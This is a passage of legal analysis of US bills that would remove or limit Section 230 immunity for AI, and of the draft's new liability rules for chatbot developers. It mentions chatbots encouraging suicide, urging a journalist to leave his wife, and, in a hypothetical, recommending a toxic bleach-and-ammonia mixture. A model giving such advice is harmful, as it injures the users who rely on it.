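A bill that excludes AI from Section 230 can suggest that Section 230 covers AI now. If Congress then fails to pass it, a company might argue that even its critics in the Senate thought the immunity applied. Courts generally give little weight to bills that did not pass, but the sponsors made the argument easier by describing their bill inconsistently. They said in a 2023 press release that the bill would "clarify" that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, but also that it would add a clause that "strips immunity from AI companies". *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves*, a later release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a government deal that "currently shields" those companies.

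Hawley did the same on the Senate floor. He said that every AI company he had questioned at Judiciary Committee hearings that year had denied that Section 230 covered its AI. He also said that a parent whose child had received suicide advice from a chatbot could not "even be heard in court". If the companies were right, Section 230 was not keeping such parents out of court. Families have since brought such cases, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, without any change to the law.

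Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, believes the text of Section 230 already excludes AI output, but he still wants Congress to say so explicitly. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026), given to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Blackburn released her draft, he pointed to *Zeran* as a warning of how broadly courts may read the immunity when Congress gives them no guidance. He wanted Congress to act before a court read it that broadly for AI.

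Carson would make a narrower exclusion than S. 1993 did. He accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that hosts users' posts, including posts made with AI tools, and he would deny protection only for the output of a company's own model. Such a rule would meet most of the coalition's objections, but it would leave open who is responsible when a model repeats what a user wrote.

### Hawley's attempt to pass it in December 2023

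On 13 December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Senate was debating the annual defence bill, so the exchange appears in the Congressional Record under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

Hawley described a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife, and another in which a chatbot encouraged a man who later killed himself. He cited figures showing that 58 per cent of children had used generative AI in the past year, and that almost 30 per cent had used it to deal with anxiety or mental health problems. He argued that parents should be able to sue AI companies, as people had sued Johnson & Johnson over asbestos in baby powder.

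Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* responded that the journalist had prodded Bing at length to get that answer, and asked what legal claim he could have had against Microsoft. The legal question matters more for the bill, because advising a man to leave his wife is lawful and removing Section 230 would not have changed that.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected because his committee was responsible for the bill but had not held a hearing on it or considered amendments. He also opposed the bill itself. American AI start-ups had attracted more than $38 billion that year, over 14 times as much as Chinese ones, and Cruz did not want to risk that lead by "unleashing trial lawyers" on the whole industry. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he wanted to take it away only from companies that suppressed speech. He feared that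 repealing it would lead to more censorship.

Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favoured letting people sue technology companies instead of regulating them in detail. Cruz replied that he was still open to using liability if Congress aimed it at specific harmful conduct. His objection was enough to block the bill. Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), a legislative tracker, lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

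### AI and Section 230 in the next Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal do not appear to have reintroduced S. 1993 in 2025 or 2026. The closest successor is the Deepfake Liability Act, which Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, introduced on 1 December 2025. They were responding to sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people) and the "nudification" apps that produce them, according to *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025), from the Office of Representative Jake Auchincloss.

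The Deepfake Liability Act would make platforms' immunity conditional. According to Deseret News' *Reps. Maloy and Auchincloss introduce Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), a company would have to take basic steps against cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, respond to victims' reports, investigate credible complaints, and remove intimate or privacy-violating content that victims identify. The bill would also make clear that Section 230 does not automatically cover AI-generated content. The word "automatically" leaves room for Section 230 to cover some of that content, whereas S. 1993 would have removed (c)(1) from every claim involving generative AI.

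The Algorithm Accountability Act, introduced in the House ten days earlier, would also narrow Section 230, but it targets certain social media platforms. The House sent both bills to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Bills to end Section 230 for everyone

Full repeal had supporters in both parties well before Blackburn's draft. In May 2024 the two leading members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democrat Frank Pallone, published a draft with one provision. Brown quotes it in *The Worst Section 230 Bill Yet*: "This section shall have no force or effect after December 31, 2025."

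The committee leaders behind the draft wanted its deadline to force a negotiation. In an opinion article reproduced in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Energy and Commerce Leaders Unveil Bipartisan Draft Legislation to Sunset Section 230* (2024), they gave technology companies 18 months to help Congress write a replacement or "lose Section 230 protections entirely". A subcommittee document quoted in Proskauer's *A Final Bow for Section 230* stated that the intent was "not to have Section 230 actually sunset". Congress passed neither the draft nor a replacement, and Section 230 remained in force after the deadline.

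Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, revived the idea in December 2025 with H.R. 6746, which would end Section 230 after 31 December 2026. She too presented the deadline as a way to make Congress reform the law, in her office's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025). The bill had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* (2026).

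The Senate version has much more support. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, introduced S. 3546, the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), on 17 December 2025 with Richard Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and eight other senators. The ten sponsors, five Republicans and five Democrats, include Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn. The bill would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. Most of its text adjusts other federal laws that refer to Section 230. For example, it would move the definition of "interactive computer service" to another part of the Communications Act, because several criminal statutes rely on it.

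Neither S. 3546 nor the eight senators quoted in the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) mention AI. The senators talk mainly about social media and child safety, and they had different reasons for supporting the bill. Graham wanted people harmed by social media to have their day in court, while Blumenthal described the bill as a demand that companies "negotiate sensible reforms now" or lose their immunity for good. Blackburn wanted to stop platforms from silencing conservatives, although Cruz, who shared that aim, had warned two years earlier that repeal would make censorship worse. Blackburn's own AI plan, published the same month as the bill, did not yet include repeal.

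Representative Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, introduced a faster repeal on 13 January 2026. His bill, H.R. 7045, the *Promoting Responsible Online Technology and Ensuring Consumer Trust Act* (2026), or PROTECT Act, makes nearly the same changes as S. 3546 but takes effect on the day of enactment. This would give companies no transition period and Congress no time to negotiate a replacement before the immunity ended.

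Patronis has tied repeal to AI more openly than the Senate sponsors. He complained in Office of Representative Jimmy Patronis' *Congressman Patronis Files "PROTECT" Act to Repeal Section 230* (2026) that nobody was responsible when a chatbot told children the world would be better without them. In April, after victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleged that the gunman had links to ChatGPT, he said in Office of Representative Jimmy Patronis' *Congressman Patronis Calls for Accountability* (2026) that victims would be denied justice "as long as Section 230 stands".

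ChatGPT is a poor example for this argument because Section 230 probably does not protect its output. The bill would matter far more to a lawsuit over users' posts on a social network.

### The RISE Act: protecting developers who disclose

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced S. 2081, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which would give some AI developers a new immunity without amending Section 230. It would protect a developer from civil suits over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, Lummis argued that developers faced legal risk even when trained professionals used their tools responsibly, and that liability standards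 differed from state to state.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the system's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden ones such as the system prompt. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

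The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If missing the deadline led to harm, the developer would lose immunity for that harm. The bill would not protect reckless or wilful misconduct, and it would not affect state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

Suppose a doctor relies on an AI tool that gives the wrong dose of a drug. If the developer had met the RISE Act's conditions, the patient could not sue it for ordinary negligence, even if it should have foreseen that the error would cause harm. The patient could still sue the doctor, whom the bill does not protect. Under Section 230, a court would ask who created the false information, but the RISE Act would protect the developer even if its own system had plainly made it up. The bill would not protect the maker of a companion chatbot that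 a teenager uses at home, because no professional is involved.

### How the bills compare

Unlike the earlier repeal bills, Blackburn's draft would create new grounds for lawsuits through its separate liability titles. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* predicts "significant litigation opportunities" from combining those titles with repeal. The table compares the draft with the bills that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230, ended Section 230 or granted a new immunity.

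| Bill | What it would remove | Who would lose protection | When | New right to sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, S. 1993 (2023) | All of Section 230 except (c)(2)(A), for claims involving generative AI | Online services that use or provide generative AI | On enactment | No |
| House sunset draft (2024) | All of Section 230 | All services and users | After 31 December 2025 | No |
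| RISE Act, S. 2081 (2025) | Nothing from Section 230; it would bar some claims over AI errors in professional work | Nobody; qualifying developers would gain protection | 1 December 2025 | No |
| Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act, H.R. 6746 (2025) | All of Section 230 | All services and users | After 31 December 2026 | No |
| Sunset Section 230 Act, S. 3546 (2025) | All of Section 230 | All services and users | Two years after enactment | No |
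| PROTECT Act, H.R. 7045 (2026) | All of Section 230 | All services and users | On enactment | No |
| Blackburn's draft (2026) | All of Section 230, through Title III | All services and users | Two years after enactment | Yes, in separate titles, including the AI LEAD Act |

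## What the draft's repeal title would change

Title III fills about five of the draft's 291 pages. Section 301 names it the Sunset Section 230 Act. Section 302 repeals Section 230 in one sentence, amends ten laws and parts of the U.S. Code that refer to it, and delays these changes for two years. The title makes no exception for any kind of service, provides no replacement and contains no clause on AI. Its operative text is identical to that of S. 3546, the Senate repeal bill that Blackburn cosponsored.

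Copying the text of S. 3546 created a minor ambiguity about when the repeal takes effect. Both versions delay "the amendments made by this section" for two years, but the draft also has a default start date of 180 days after enactment. A litigant could argue that a repeal is not an "amendment" and that Section 230 would therefore end after 180 days. The argument is weak, because the adjustments to other laws would then take effect eighteen months after the repeal that makes them necessary. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) reads the repeal title as ending Section 230 after two years, as does the law firm Manatt.

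### From reform to repeal

Senator Marsha Blackburn's first version of the plan was much milder. In December 2025 her office published a section-by-section summary that proposed two changes to Section 230. Online services would have to tell users that parental controls are commercially available. A "Bad Samaritan" carve-out would expose a platform to civil suits if it had "purposefully" solicited or facilitated posts by others that broke federal criminal law.

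Much of this was already in force. The notes in the U.S. Code show that Section 230(d) has required a similar notice since 1998. A policy statement in Section 230(b)(4) already contains, almost word for word, the summary's stated aim of encouraging filtering technologies that help parents restrict what their children see. The carve-out was the only substantial change, and the press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did not mention it.

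The Department of Justice had already proposed such a carve-out for "truly bad actors" in 2020, as part of reforms meant to preserve the core of the immunity for defamation. Draft legislation from the White House later that year would have applied the carve-out to a service that acted "with the conscious object to promote, solicit, or facilitate" certain material or activity by someone else.

Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Marsha Blackburn Bundles Every Bad Tech Bill Into One, Slaps Trump's Name* that the carve-out would amount to repeal, because every platform would have to show in expensive litigation that it had not "facilitated" a crime. He also thought it unnecessary, since Section 230 already exempts federal criminal law. But that exemption is for prosecutions, and most courts still apply Section 230 in civil suits, which the carve-out covered. His point about litigation costs is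 stronger, although the word "purposefully" would have let judges dismiss a complaint alleging only that an algorithm had shown somebody a post.

Under the December plan, a search engine that accurately summarised a libellous web page would have kept whatever immunity it has now, because defamation is not a federal crime. A site that invited people to upload AI models for producing child sexual abuse images would have lost its immunity. Title III would remove immunity from both.

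Blackburn cosponsored S. 3546, which would fully repeal Section 230, two days before her office published the December plan, which proposed a narrower reform. The March summary gives no reason for choosing repeal. Repeal would also remove the parental-control notice that the December plan had advertised. Title IV would require platforms that minors use to offer their own parental tools, but it exempts broadband companies, which would no longer have to tell new customers about such controls.

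### Changes to other federal laws

Several federal statutes, including laws on obscenity, online gambling and the promotion of prostitution, use Section 230's definition of "interactive computer service." Title III would move that definition to section 223 of the Communications Act, which deals with obscene and harassing communications.

The term "information content provider" would disappear, because none of the adjusted laws depends on it. The words "in whole or in part" and the material contribution test would then serve no purpose. Courts would decide whether a company had published an item and with what degree of fault, instead of whether it was immune because it had not helped create the item.

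The relocation contains a drafting error. Section 302 would replace paragraph (2) of section 223(h). In 1996, that paragraph contained the definition of an interactive computer service, as the text reproduced by Digital Law Online shows. But the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) moved the definitions to subsection (i) and used subsection (h) for new crimes of publishing intimate images without consent. Paragraph (2) now covers authentic images, and paragraph (3) covers deepfakes.

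Read literally, Title III would replace the crime involving authentic images with a definition. The deepfake crime would survive, but the definition it relies on would refer to a section that no longer existed. S. 3546 has the same error. Courts sometimes correct obvious drafting mistakes, but they are reluctant to do so when the correction would hurt a criminal defendant, so Congress should fix both problems before passing either bill.

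Two other adjustments would make substantive changes, one to record-keeping rules for sexually explicit images and the other to the law on online sales of controlled substances. Both laws exempt companies that carry or host other people's material without selecting or altering it, and both provide that deleting a particular item in a manner consistent with Section 230(c) does not count as selection or alteration. Title III would strike the provision on deletion. A host that removed one illegal drug advertisement but missed another might then have to argue that it had not selected content, a problem similar to the one Prodigy faced in 1995. The drafters could have avoided this by keeping the provision and removing only its reference to Section 230.

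A 2010 law, codified at 28 U.S.C. 4102, limits when American courts may enforce foreign defamation judgments. Subsection (c) also bars courts from enforcing such a judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230. Title III would strike that subsection but keep the law's general rule, which requires the person seeking enforcement to show either that the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does or that the defendant would have lost in an American court.

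An English court might order an American review site to pay damages because a diner falsely accused a chef of serving spoiled fish. The site can now resist enforcement in the United States because someone else wrote the review. After repeal, it would have to rely on free-speech protections. If the site's own chatbot had invented the accusation, striking subsection (c) would make little difference, because Section 230 probably does not protect such output now.

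Section 2 of the draft published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office defines an AI chatbot as "any interactive computer service or software application" that accepts open-ended input and produces new content its developer did not fully determine in advance. During the two years before repeal, an AI company might cite this definition as a sign that Congress thinks Section 230 covers chatbots.

The definition would do little to help a company claim immunity. Being an interactive computer service satisfies only the first of the three conditions. The company would still have to show that someone else had provided the information, and the definition's reference to "new expressive content" suggests otherwise. The definition also applies only within the draft, so it would not amend Section 230.

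### What services would lose besides (c)(1)

Most of the debate about repeal concerns subsection (c)(1), but Title III would remove the whole section.

| Part of Section 230 | What it does now | What would be left after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| (c)(1) | Bars suits that treat a service as the publisher of other people's content | State law on defamation and other wrongs, within First Amendment limits |
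| (c)(2)(A) | Protects good-faith removal of objectionable material | Contract terms, the First Amendment and some narrower statutes |
| (c)(2)(B) | Protects suppliers of filtering tools | Ordinary defences |
| (d) | Makes services tell new customers about parental controls | Title IV's rules for some platforms |
| (e)(3) | Blocks inconsistent state and local law | Constitutional limits and other federal statutes |

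Without (c)(2)(A), a site would need another defense if a user sued it for deleting a post. Most sites reserve the right in their terms of service to remove material. They could also rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed. Title III would also leave in place a protection in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Under that act, a platform is not liable for removing, in good faith, what appears to be an unlawfully published intimate image, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

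AI companies may have more to lose from the repeal of (c)(2) than of (c)(1). Subsection (c)(2)(A) is not limited to third-party content, so a company might invoke it against a customer who complained that a safety filter had blocked a chatbot's answer. Subsection (c)(2)(B) could protect a firm that sells websites an AI system for detecting abusive posts. If the system wrongly labelled a business's advertisements as fraudulent and a website blocked them, the business might sue the supplier. After repeal, the supplier could still argue that it had acted reasonably or owed the business no duty, but those arguments often depend on evidence and are harder to win on a motion to dismiss.

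Repealing (e)(3) would give state legislatures much more freedom. California, for example, has passed a law that aims to hold social media companies liable for failing to remove child sexual abuse material or for knowingly facilitating the commercial sexual exploitation of children. *The Price of Protection* (Humeston, 2025), a law review article, argues that Congress should amend Section 230 so that such laws can "fully function". Repeal would remove the obstacle to these laws, but also to state laws that Humeston might not support.

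Repeal would end a uniform federal rule and leave hosts subject to every state's defamation and negligence law, even though the draft is presented as a single national rulebook. Section 1701 preserves generally applicable state law, so Barnes & Thornburg advised clients not to assume they could end their state AI compliance programmes. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, also expected state rules on bias audits and automated decisions to survive.

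### The law that would apply to hosts

After repeal, a person defamed by a user's post could ask a court to treat the host as a publisher or a distributor. The difference matters most before anyone complains about the post, because a distributor is not liable for defamation it has no reason to know about.

Courts would have little online case law to guide them, because Section 230 displaced most of it almost as soon as it began. They would not have to follow the Prodigy ruling, which came from a single trial court. Graw Leary (2024) testified to a House committee that the ruling was contrary to "precedent and reality". In a later case, *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court took a different view. It held under common law, without relying on Section 230, that the same company was not the publisher of messages an impostor had sent in a teenager's name. At least in New York, a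 site that moderates some posts would therefore have a good argument that doing so does not make it the publisher of the rest.

The First Amendment would also limit liability. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that the bookseller knew its contents. Later cases require public officials and public figures to prove that a defendant knew a defamatory statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Private individuals must generally prove at least negligence. So a legislature could not hold hosts liable for every false statement their users post.

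These rules would protect many hosts until someone complained. If the chef wrote to the review site to deny serving spoiled fish, the site would know about the accusation but could not easily check it. Removing the review would be cheaper than defending a lawsuit, even if the diner had told the truth. Experts quoted by The Washington Times (2026) warned that platforms would either remove too much or stop moderating.

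A host could still win such a case, but it would usually take longer. Section 230 can end a suit early because the complaint often shows whether someone else wrote the post. A court may need internal emails and testimony to decide what the host knew and whether it responded reasonably. The First Amendment does not guarantee a quick dismissal when those facts are in dispute.

### How much different AI businesses would lose

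Repeal would matter most to AI businesses that carry or repeat other people's material and least to those whose systems generate their own.

Repeal would take very little protection from a chatbot maker whose model invents an accusation, because the company is probably already an information content provider of its model's output. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's algorithmic recommendations because they were the company's own speech. A court that treats recommending videos as a company's own speech would have even more reason to treat the text its chatbot generates that way.

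Repeal would take away a chatbot company's best argument in a narrow set of cases, where a user typed in a libel and asked the chatbot to polish or translate it. The company would also lose the bargaining power it gets from uncertainty over whether Section 230 protects it. Plaintiffs now have to spend months arguing over whether the law applies. After repeal, they could go straight to whether the company was at fault.

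Under cases such as *O'Kroley*, Section 230 strongly protects a search engine that shows links and short extracts. After repeal, the search engine could argue that it resembles a library catalogue and should be liable, if at all, only after learning of a libel. An AI summary of the same pages would be harder to defend on that basis, because under the common law someone who repeats a libel is generally as responsible as the person who first made it, and accurately attributing it to a source is not always a defence. The search engine would therefore lose real protection for faithful summaries of false pages, but repeal would change little for errors that its own model introduced.

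The plaintiff would still have trouble proving fault. A company that summarises billions of pages does not know that one of them contains a lie, and a court might find that the company had no reason to check. Fault would be easier to prove if the system kept repeating the error after the victim had reported it.

**Sites with user-made characters.** Repeal would expose companies that run these sites to claims over the parts of a character that users wrote. Suppose a user gave a character a real teacher's name and described her as a child abuser. Today, the company would have a strong Section 230 defence to a suit over the description. After repeal, it would risk liability if it left the character up after the teacher complained.

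The company probably has no immunity for replies that its own model generates. If the site uses another firm's model, it may argue that the other firm provided the words. Section 230 might support that argument now, because it protects a service from liability for information that another "person or entity" provides. But the site would have difficulty showing that it played no part in developing the reply if it combines the user's instructions with its own, sends them to the model and presents the result as its product. Repeal would make the argument irrelevant to immunity, although the two companies could still dispute who was at fault.

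A **model repository** is a website where developers upload trained models for others to download. It may have more to lose from repeal than any of these other businesses, because it mainly hosts other people's files. Henderson and colleagues thought Section 230 probably protected such a site, even if it did not protect the makers of the models.

The old defamation categories would be an awkward replacement for Section 230 in cases against model repositories, because a model is a file of numerical parameters that produces no statements about anyone until someone runs it. People harmed by a model's output would be more likely to sue for negligence, arguing that the repository should have removed a model it knew to be dangerous. The repository could answer that it had no duty to control strangers who downloaded a general-purpose tool. That answer would be much less convincing if the repository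 had received repeated complaints about a model built to generate sexual images of a named actress.

Many repositories also let visitors try a model on the page. When a repository's own computers generate the output, it is no longer only a host, and its claim to immunity is already weaker. Repeal would therefore most affect plain storage and downloads. A large company could more easily pay to defend against lawsuits over these services than a university or volunteer group that hosts models for free.

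Whether any of these businesses owed the injured person a duty would depend on state law or on the draft's separate liability titles.

### Conduct before the repeal date

Title III sets a date for repeal but does not specify whether Section 230 would still protect a service sued after that date over something that happened earlier. Congress was more explicit when it added the sex-trafficking exception in 2018, providing that the exception would apply whether the alleged conduct occurred "before, on, or after" the date of enactment.

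Courts would start with *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work, and while her case was on appeal Congress passed a law that allowed damages for such claims. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new law to the earlier harassment. It set out a test with two main steps:

1. If Congress has clearly stated whether a law applies to past conduct, courts follow that instruction.
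2. If it has not, courts ask whether applying the law would take away rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If so, they presume that the law does not apply.

The Court added that an effective date alone does not suggest that a law applies to earlier conduct. It treated changes to procedure and jurisdiction differently, as courts can often apply these in suits over past events.

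A host would have a strong case under this test, because it was immune when it carried the post and applying the repeal would make it liable for the same act. *Hughes Aircraft v. Schumer* (1997) supports this reading. Congress had removed a defence to certain suits over fraud against the government, and the Supreme Court declined to apply the change to earlier conduct because losing a defence changed the substance of the claim. The two-year delay also suggests that Congress would want to give services time to adapt, and that time would be less useful if they were already liable for their old decisions.

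Plaintiffs would reply that Section 230 only blocks lawsuits and has never made defamation lawful. On that view, repeal would be much like a procedural change, because it would let them sue on a claim that already existed. They could cite *Zeran*, in which the appeals court applied Section 230 to messages posted about ten months before Congress enacted it, because Zeran sued after the enactment. They might argue that if the filing date determined when the immunity began, it should also determine when the immunity ends.

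The comparison with *Zeran* has a weakness. The court there relied on Section 230's words "No cause of action may be brought", which it read as a clear instruction about new lawsuits. Title III has no equivalent instruction to allow suits over old conduct. Most of the argument therefore favours hosts, though Congress could settle the matter either way by adding one sentence.

Short filing deadlines would limit the dispute's effect on defamation cases. Many states give people only a year or two to sue, so a claim over a post from before enactment would often expire before the repeal took effect. Other claims can last longer, especially when the injured person was a child.

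The effect of repeal would be less clear for material posted before the repeal date that stayed online after it. Most states treat an online post as published once, on the day it first appears, so a host could argue that the relevant conduct came before repeal. But if the victim complained after repeal and the host left the post up, the victim could sue over that decision. A repository would face the same problem with a model uploaded before repeal and downloaded afterwards.

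A chatbot's answers are easier to date because the system generates each one when a user asks for it. Even if a company trained and released its model years before the repeal took effect, an answer generated after that date would be new conduct, and the company could no longer use Section 230 as a defence to a claim over it.

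## The new liability rules for AI developers

Repeal alone would give injured people no new claims, so the draft relies on other titles to create them. Title I would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care, and Title V would create crimes and age-check duties for companies that offer chatbots. Only Title VII would give private individuals a right to sue. They could sue the makers of AI systems under rules adapted from product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products. None of the three titles mentions Section 230.

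### Title I: reasonable care by chatbot developers

Under section 101, a developer must take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating a chatbot to prevent and reduce harm to its users. The duty covers a harm only if a reasonable person would agree that the developer could have foreseen it and that the chatbot's design, development and operation contributed to it. Section 101 applies only to chatbots, although *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a summary of the draft from Senator Blackburn's office, describes a duty on "AI developers" in general. The draft's definition of a chatbot also leaves out those that can discuss only one narrow subject, so it probably excludes an airline's booking assistant.

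The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules setting minimum safeguards. The draft sets no deadline for them and gives no examples. The law firm Fox Rothschild calls the duty "vague", though it expects the FTC's rules to help. Until the rules exist, developers would have to decide what reasonable care requires. The FTC could enforce the title with its existing powers against unfair or deceptive business practices.

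State attorneys general could also sue for court orders or for compensation on behalf of residents, but not while the FTC is already suing the same company. They could sue when a "covered platform" has violated Title I, but that title imposes its duty on chatbot developers and never defines "covered platform." Title IV defines the term as social networks, games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors are likely to use. A chatbot developer could therefore argue that the states have no power to sue it. A court would probably reject that argument, because only chatbot developers can violate Title I and the clause would otherwise have little effect.

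A parent could complain to the FTC or a state attorney general but could not sue under Title I. The duty also protects only a chatbot's users, not a stranger attacked by a user or a person falsely accused of a crime in the chatbot's output.

### Title V: the GUARD Act's offences and fines

The GUARD Act would create two federal crimes. The first would be designing, developing or offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it might solicit or encourage minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct or make images of it. The second would cover chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $100,000 but no prison term. Companies would also have to verify every user's age, keep minors away from AI companions, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. Companies that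 broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. The U.S. Attorney General could sue for those penalties, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to stop the violation.

### Title VII: four ways to sue a developer

Title VII, the AI LEAD Act, classifies every AI system as a product. American courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). Lanphear (2025), a Reed Smith lawyer who criticised the original bill on a product liability blog, notes that recent decisions have begun allowing product claims over software and AI. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the original bill's two sponsors, said parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car if it breaks and injures their child, and asked why AI should be different (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation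 Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

Suppose a household-advice chatbot tells someone to clean a bathroom with bleach and ammonia, and the fumes injure them. Section 711 would give the injured person four grounds for suing. For each, they would have to show that their claim was more likely than not true and that the developer's failure or a defect in the chatbot was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to justify liability.

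| Ground | What else the claimant must prove | In the bleach example |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care with the design | It left out a filter for dangerous chemical mixtures |
| Inadequate warning | The developer did not take reasonable care with instructions or warnings | It never told users that safety advice could be wrong |
| Broken promise (express warranty) | The developer made a promise or factual claim about the product, which the product did not meet | Its website said chemists had checked every answer |
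| Dangerous defect (strict liability) | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed | It recommended a poisonous mixture in reply to an ordinary question |

In a design claim, the claimant must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, suggests content filters, behavioural guardrails and human oversight as possible alternatives. It connects the test to Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

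If a filter costing $200,000 a year would prevent a 10 per cent annual chance of a $5 million injury, the chatbot's developer should have installed it, because the expected loss is $500,000 a year. Real cases would be harder to calculate, because a filter also blocks some useful answers and the probability of a rare failure may be unknown. The draft waives the alternative-design requirement if a design is "manifestly unreasonable". That might cover an app whose only function is to make sexual images of people without their consent, since the obvious alternative would be not to sell it.

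A claimant alleging an inadequate warning must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer does not have to warn of dangers that are open and obvious to an ordinary user. If the user is under 18, however, the court must presume that the danger was not obvious.

Under these rules, a court considers what the developer knew when the product "left the developer's control". That test works for a toy car, but a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers may never leave the developer's control. A court might then consider everything the developer had learned up to the harmful conversation, including from earlier complaints.

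### Unexpected behaviour and the range of harm

Title VII's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, training and testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the finished system. A developer therefore could not defeat a claim by showing that it never intended the chatbot to give advice about chemicals. The claimant would still have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, but not that the developer could have predicted the chatbot's exact words.

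"Harm" covers physical injury, death and property damage, as product liability law usually does, but also financial loss, damage to reputation, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable ...". Lanphear asks what such a distortion is and how anyone would prove it. It is also unclear whether "highly offensive" limits only claims about distorted behaviour or also claims for emotional distress, which appears earlier in the same phrase. On the broader reading of the title, someone could sue over ordinary distress if they could prove one of the four grounds.

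### How strict is the strict liability?

Under the fourth ground, a developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the injured person. The ground covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use.

The draft does not define a "defective condition". It applies the alternative-design rule to claims of careless design, and the rules on knowledge and obvious dangers to claims of inadequate warnings. A claimant could therefore try to avoid these rules by relying on strict liability. In the bleach case, the claimant might argue that a household assistant that recommends poison gas is plainly defective, even if no one could have built a better one.

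The developer would have a good reply based on the history of product liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts have moved "strict" liability towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, by asking for an alternative design or an adequate warning. They have kept liability strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. Lanphear observes that the AI LEAD Act has no separate claim for manufacturing defects and puts all strict liability into one category. A court would have to decide whether a rare dangerous answer is more like a cracked bottle or a badly designed one. The answer could determine the outcome of many cases, and Congress should settle it in the bill's text.

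### How breaking an FTC rule could help a private claimant

Title I does not allow private suits, but private claimants could use Title I's rules through Title VII. Under section 711(b)(4), a court must deem a product defective if the product does not comply with an applicable product safety statute or regulation. The finding covers only the risks the statute or regulation was meant to reduce.

Suppose the FTC used Title I to require chatbots to block instructions for making toxic gas. The bleach case would then run as follows:

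1. The developer releases its chatbot without the required block, which violates the FTC's rule.
2. The FTC or a state attorney general could sue under Title I, but the injured person could not.
3. The injured person sues under Title VII for careless design and points to the violation.
4. The court deems the chatbot defective with respect to toxic gas.
5. The claimant still has to prove that the missing block caused the injury.

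The developer might argue that the claimant must separately prove carelessness and an alternative design. The text does not settle this, but "deemed defective" would mean little if the claimant had to prove the defect anyway. The developer could also argue that a rule about its own conduct is not a "product safety" regulation, a term the draft does not define. That argument would be weak if the rule required a specific safety feature.

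A court may consider a product's compliance with the rules as evidence but can still find the product defective, so compliance would not guarantee protection from lawsuits. Lanphear calls this biased and notes that it goes further than the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which only presumes a defect when a product breaks safety rules.

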